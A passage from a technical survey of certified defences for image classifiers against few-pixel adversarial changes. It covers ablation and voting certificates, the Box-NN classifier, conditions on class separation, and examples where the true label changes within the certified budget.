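| ImageNet, s = 1,000 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |

The ImageNet figures fall more slowly partly because each changed pixel appears in only 2% of the copies, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10.

Jia and colleagues compare the leading label with the runner-up instead of requiring a majority. In the MNIST example, suppose the leader has 80% of the votes and no other label has more than 3%. Changing eight pixels can at worst cut the leader to 42.2% and raise a rival to 40.8%, so the leader still wins, although 80% is below the 88% that the simpler rule requires. They also prove that the certificate is tight, meaning that no method can guarantee a larger budget from the vote shares alone, because the leader would lose or tie on some network with the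 same shares. Better certificates for ablation therefore need information about the network itself.

Guarantees designed for other distances convert poorly to pixel budgets. Turning one colour pixel from black to white moves a picture by √3 in L2 distance, so an L2 guarantee has to cover that large a distance to allow for any change to a single pixel. In the same tests, the standard L2 method certified 11.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at one pixel and none at four.

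### One group of pixels per voter

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the random sampling. They divide the pixels into separate groups, train one small network on each, and have the networks vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so k changes can alter at most k votes. If 71 networks vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog", 20 changes can at worst bring the count to 51 against 50, and "cat" still wins. This certificate holds with certainty and also covers an adversary who tampers with the same pixels in the training pictures.

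With 115 networks for CIFAR-10, each network receives only about nine of a picture's 1,024 pixels, spread evenly across the picture. Many networks vote for labels other than the top two. A run-off uses those votes by having every network choose between the two labels selected in the first round. The run-off raises the largest median certified budget from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

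Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their classifier with ablation, using the certificate of Jia and colleagues and tuning it for the largest median:

| Images | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ablation | 93.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Separate groups | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Separate groups | 87.2% | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation | 64.7% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate groups | 75.0% | 10 |
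| CIFAR-10 | Separate groups | 62.4% | 13 |

Separate groups are better at the same budget, perhaps because each network always receives the same pixel positions and can specialise in them, while an ablation network must handle any selection. They also take about 7 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 5 seconds. But extending the guarantee on CIFAR-10 by the last three pixels lowers accuracy by almost 13 percentage points.

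With 180 networks, the method certifies 41.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 24 pixels. The adversarially trained sTRADES network still labelled 61.3% correctly when sparse-AutoAttack could change 20 pixels, but a stronger attack could lower that figure, while no attack can lower the certified 41.6%. The 2025 method of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen takes the other route to a proof, making complete verification of existing networks faster rather than building a new kind of classifier.

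### When a robust and accurate classifier can exist

Voting does not take into account how the images of a class are arranged. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, ask what arrangement is needed for an accurate classifier to be robust. They call a class localized if nearly all its images lie in a region that takes up a very small share of the cube's volume.

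Their necessary condition reverses the volume argument. Suppose a classifier is right and safe at budget k on all but a share δ of images. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its images in a set with a volume of at most

exp(−k²/n) / (1 − a),

where a is the share of the cube that receives the class's label. The safe images lie more than k changes from every image with another label, so by the volume argument they can't fill much of the cube.

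This condition is weak at small budgets. If a label covers half of the cube, the bound drops below 1, the volume of the whole cube, only at 24 coordinate changes for MNIST and 324 for ImageNet. People still recognise ImageNet photographs after a few pixels change, and Pal and colleagues infer from this that ImageNet is localized. The conclusion is plausible, but when a label covers half of the cube, a few pixels are too few for the theorem to support it. If a label covers only a tiny part of the cube, its safe images necessarily fill no more than that part.

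Localization is also not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region, but enough separation between classes is. Suppose each class has a core that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2k changes of another class's core. Then some classifier is correct and safe at budget k on all but a share δ + γ of images.

To see why, take an image in its own class's core that is more than 2k changes from every other core. After k changes, it is still within k changes of its own core and more than k from the others. A classifier can therefore assign each label to the images within k changes of that label's core and no other core. The nearest-prototype classifier is a special case in which the cores are balls of radius r around prototypes that differ in D pixels, and the condition becomes 2(r + k) < D, as before.

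Separation is also almost necessary. Suppose a classifier is right and safe on all but a share δ of each class, and let each class's core be the images on which it is right and safe. Two images from different cores must be more than 2k changes apart, because otherwise the classifier would have to give two labels to an image halfway between them. So at most a share δ of any class can lie within 2k changes of another core. Whether a robust classifier can exist therefore depends on how far apart the classes are, up to a factor of two in the error.

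This is consistent with the theorems that assume widely spread classes. Pal and colleagues give an example with two small boxes, and a similar one works for pictures of MNIST's size. In it, every pixel of a dark picture lies between 0 and 0.3, and every pixel of a bright picture between 0.7 and 1, with all values in each range equally likely. The peak density of each class is (1/0.3)^784, which is too high for the formula of Shafahi and colleagues to guarantee that adversarial examples exist at any budget. At moderate budgets there may be none, because the classes differ in all 784 pixels, so a classifier can label every picture correctly and keep the same label after any 391 pixels are changed. The theorem of Dai and Gifford still applies to this classifier, but nearly all the images in the theorem's count belong to neither class.

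### Classifying by the nearest box

Pal and colleagues build a classifier from this idea, called Box-NN, which stores labelled boxes. Each box specifies a range of values for every pixel. The distance from a picture to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, since those are the pixels one would have to change to move the picture into the box. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

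Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. The label is therefore safe at budget k whenever

2k < d₂ − d₁.

With distances of 10 and 37, for example, the picture is safe at 13 pixels, because the first distance can rise to at most 23 and the second will still be at least 24. Computing a certificate requires no sampling and no more work than the classification itself.

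Learning good boxes is harder. Pal and colleagues start with boxes around randomly chosen training pictures, extending 0.1 to either side of each pixel value, and then adjust the edges. During training, they replace the count of pixels outside their ranges with a smoother measure of how far each pixel lies outside its range.

Box-NN reached a median certified budget of 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for separate groups. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. The lead on MNIST may come from the paper's formula for certified accuracy, which counts cases where 2k equals the difference in distances, although the proof requires 2k to be strictly less. If the median picture is such a case, its certificate covers 12 pixels and the two methods have the same median.

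At small budgets, the boxes also certify fewer images than several ablation settings do. Pal and colleagues report results only for these two collections because training becomes difficult on more complicated pictures. Boxes compare pictures position by position, which suits centred digits better than photographs in which a dog can appear anywhere.

### When the right answer changes within the budget

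A larger certificate is an improvement only as long as the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits so that people would see a different number, then checked whether classifiers' predictions changed too.

For the version with a pixel budget, they took a test digit and looked for the closest training digit of another class, after trying small shifts and rotations. They then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and applied the changes in only some of the clusters, to change the digit with as few pixels as possible. The search didn't use a classifier, so they could test all the classifiers on the same images.

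The same five researchers had described the experiment a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). The average change over 1,000 digits was 25.9 pixels and the median was 25. Forty people labelled a set of images, half of them unaltered and the rest altered under either a pixel budget or an L∞ budget. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. People agreed on a new digit this often for 55% of the images altered under a pixel budget and for none of the unaltered ones. On the successful images, classifiers trained for robustness agreed with people less than 58% of the time.

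The clearest case is a network that had certificates for 87% of the test digits, covering any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (L∞ distance). Among digits altered within that limit, the network agreed with people on 60% of those altered by a program and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificates were still valid, because they guaranteed only that the network would repeat the original label, even where people now saw another digit.

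The same can happen with pixel budgets. A certificate for 20 pixels on the handwritten 3 would guarantee the wrong answer for the 5 that Tramèr and colleagues made from it. The best median guarantee on MNIST, 12 or 13 pixels, is below the typical change of 25, although a better search might find shorter changes. But if two digits of different classes are 25 pixels apart, no classifier that labels both correctly can be safe at 13 pixels on both. Guarantees on MNIST probably can't get much larger without causing mistakes on such digits.

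A smaller budget avoids the forced mistakes but leaves many harmless changes uncovered, since the 3 may still be readable under far more than 20 scattered specks. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that solves this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

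Jacobsen and colleagues treat the constant classifier as the extreme case, because an adversary can turn a correctly labelled picture into one of any other class without changing the classifier's output. Yet a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" is right on 10% of the test set and has a certificate for each of those pictures at every budget. Ablation with 75 kept pixels cannot certify any picture for budgets above nine pixels, so the constant classifier has higher certified accuracy from ten pixels on.

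*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns of the same problem for other distances and recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the constant classifier is easy to recognize because its ordinary accuracy is only 10%, but it is harder to recognize when the classes are uneven. If 60% of the test pictures show cats, the classifier that always answers "cat" has an accuracy of 60% and an infinite median certified budget.
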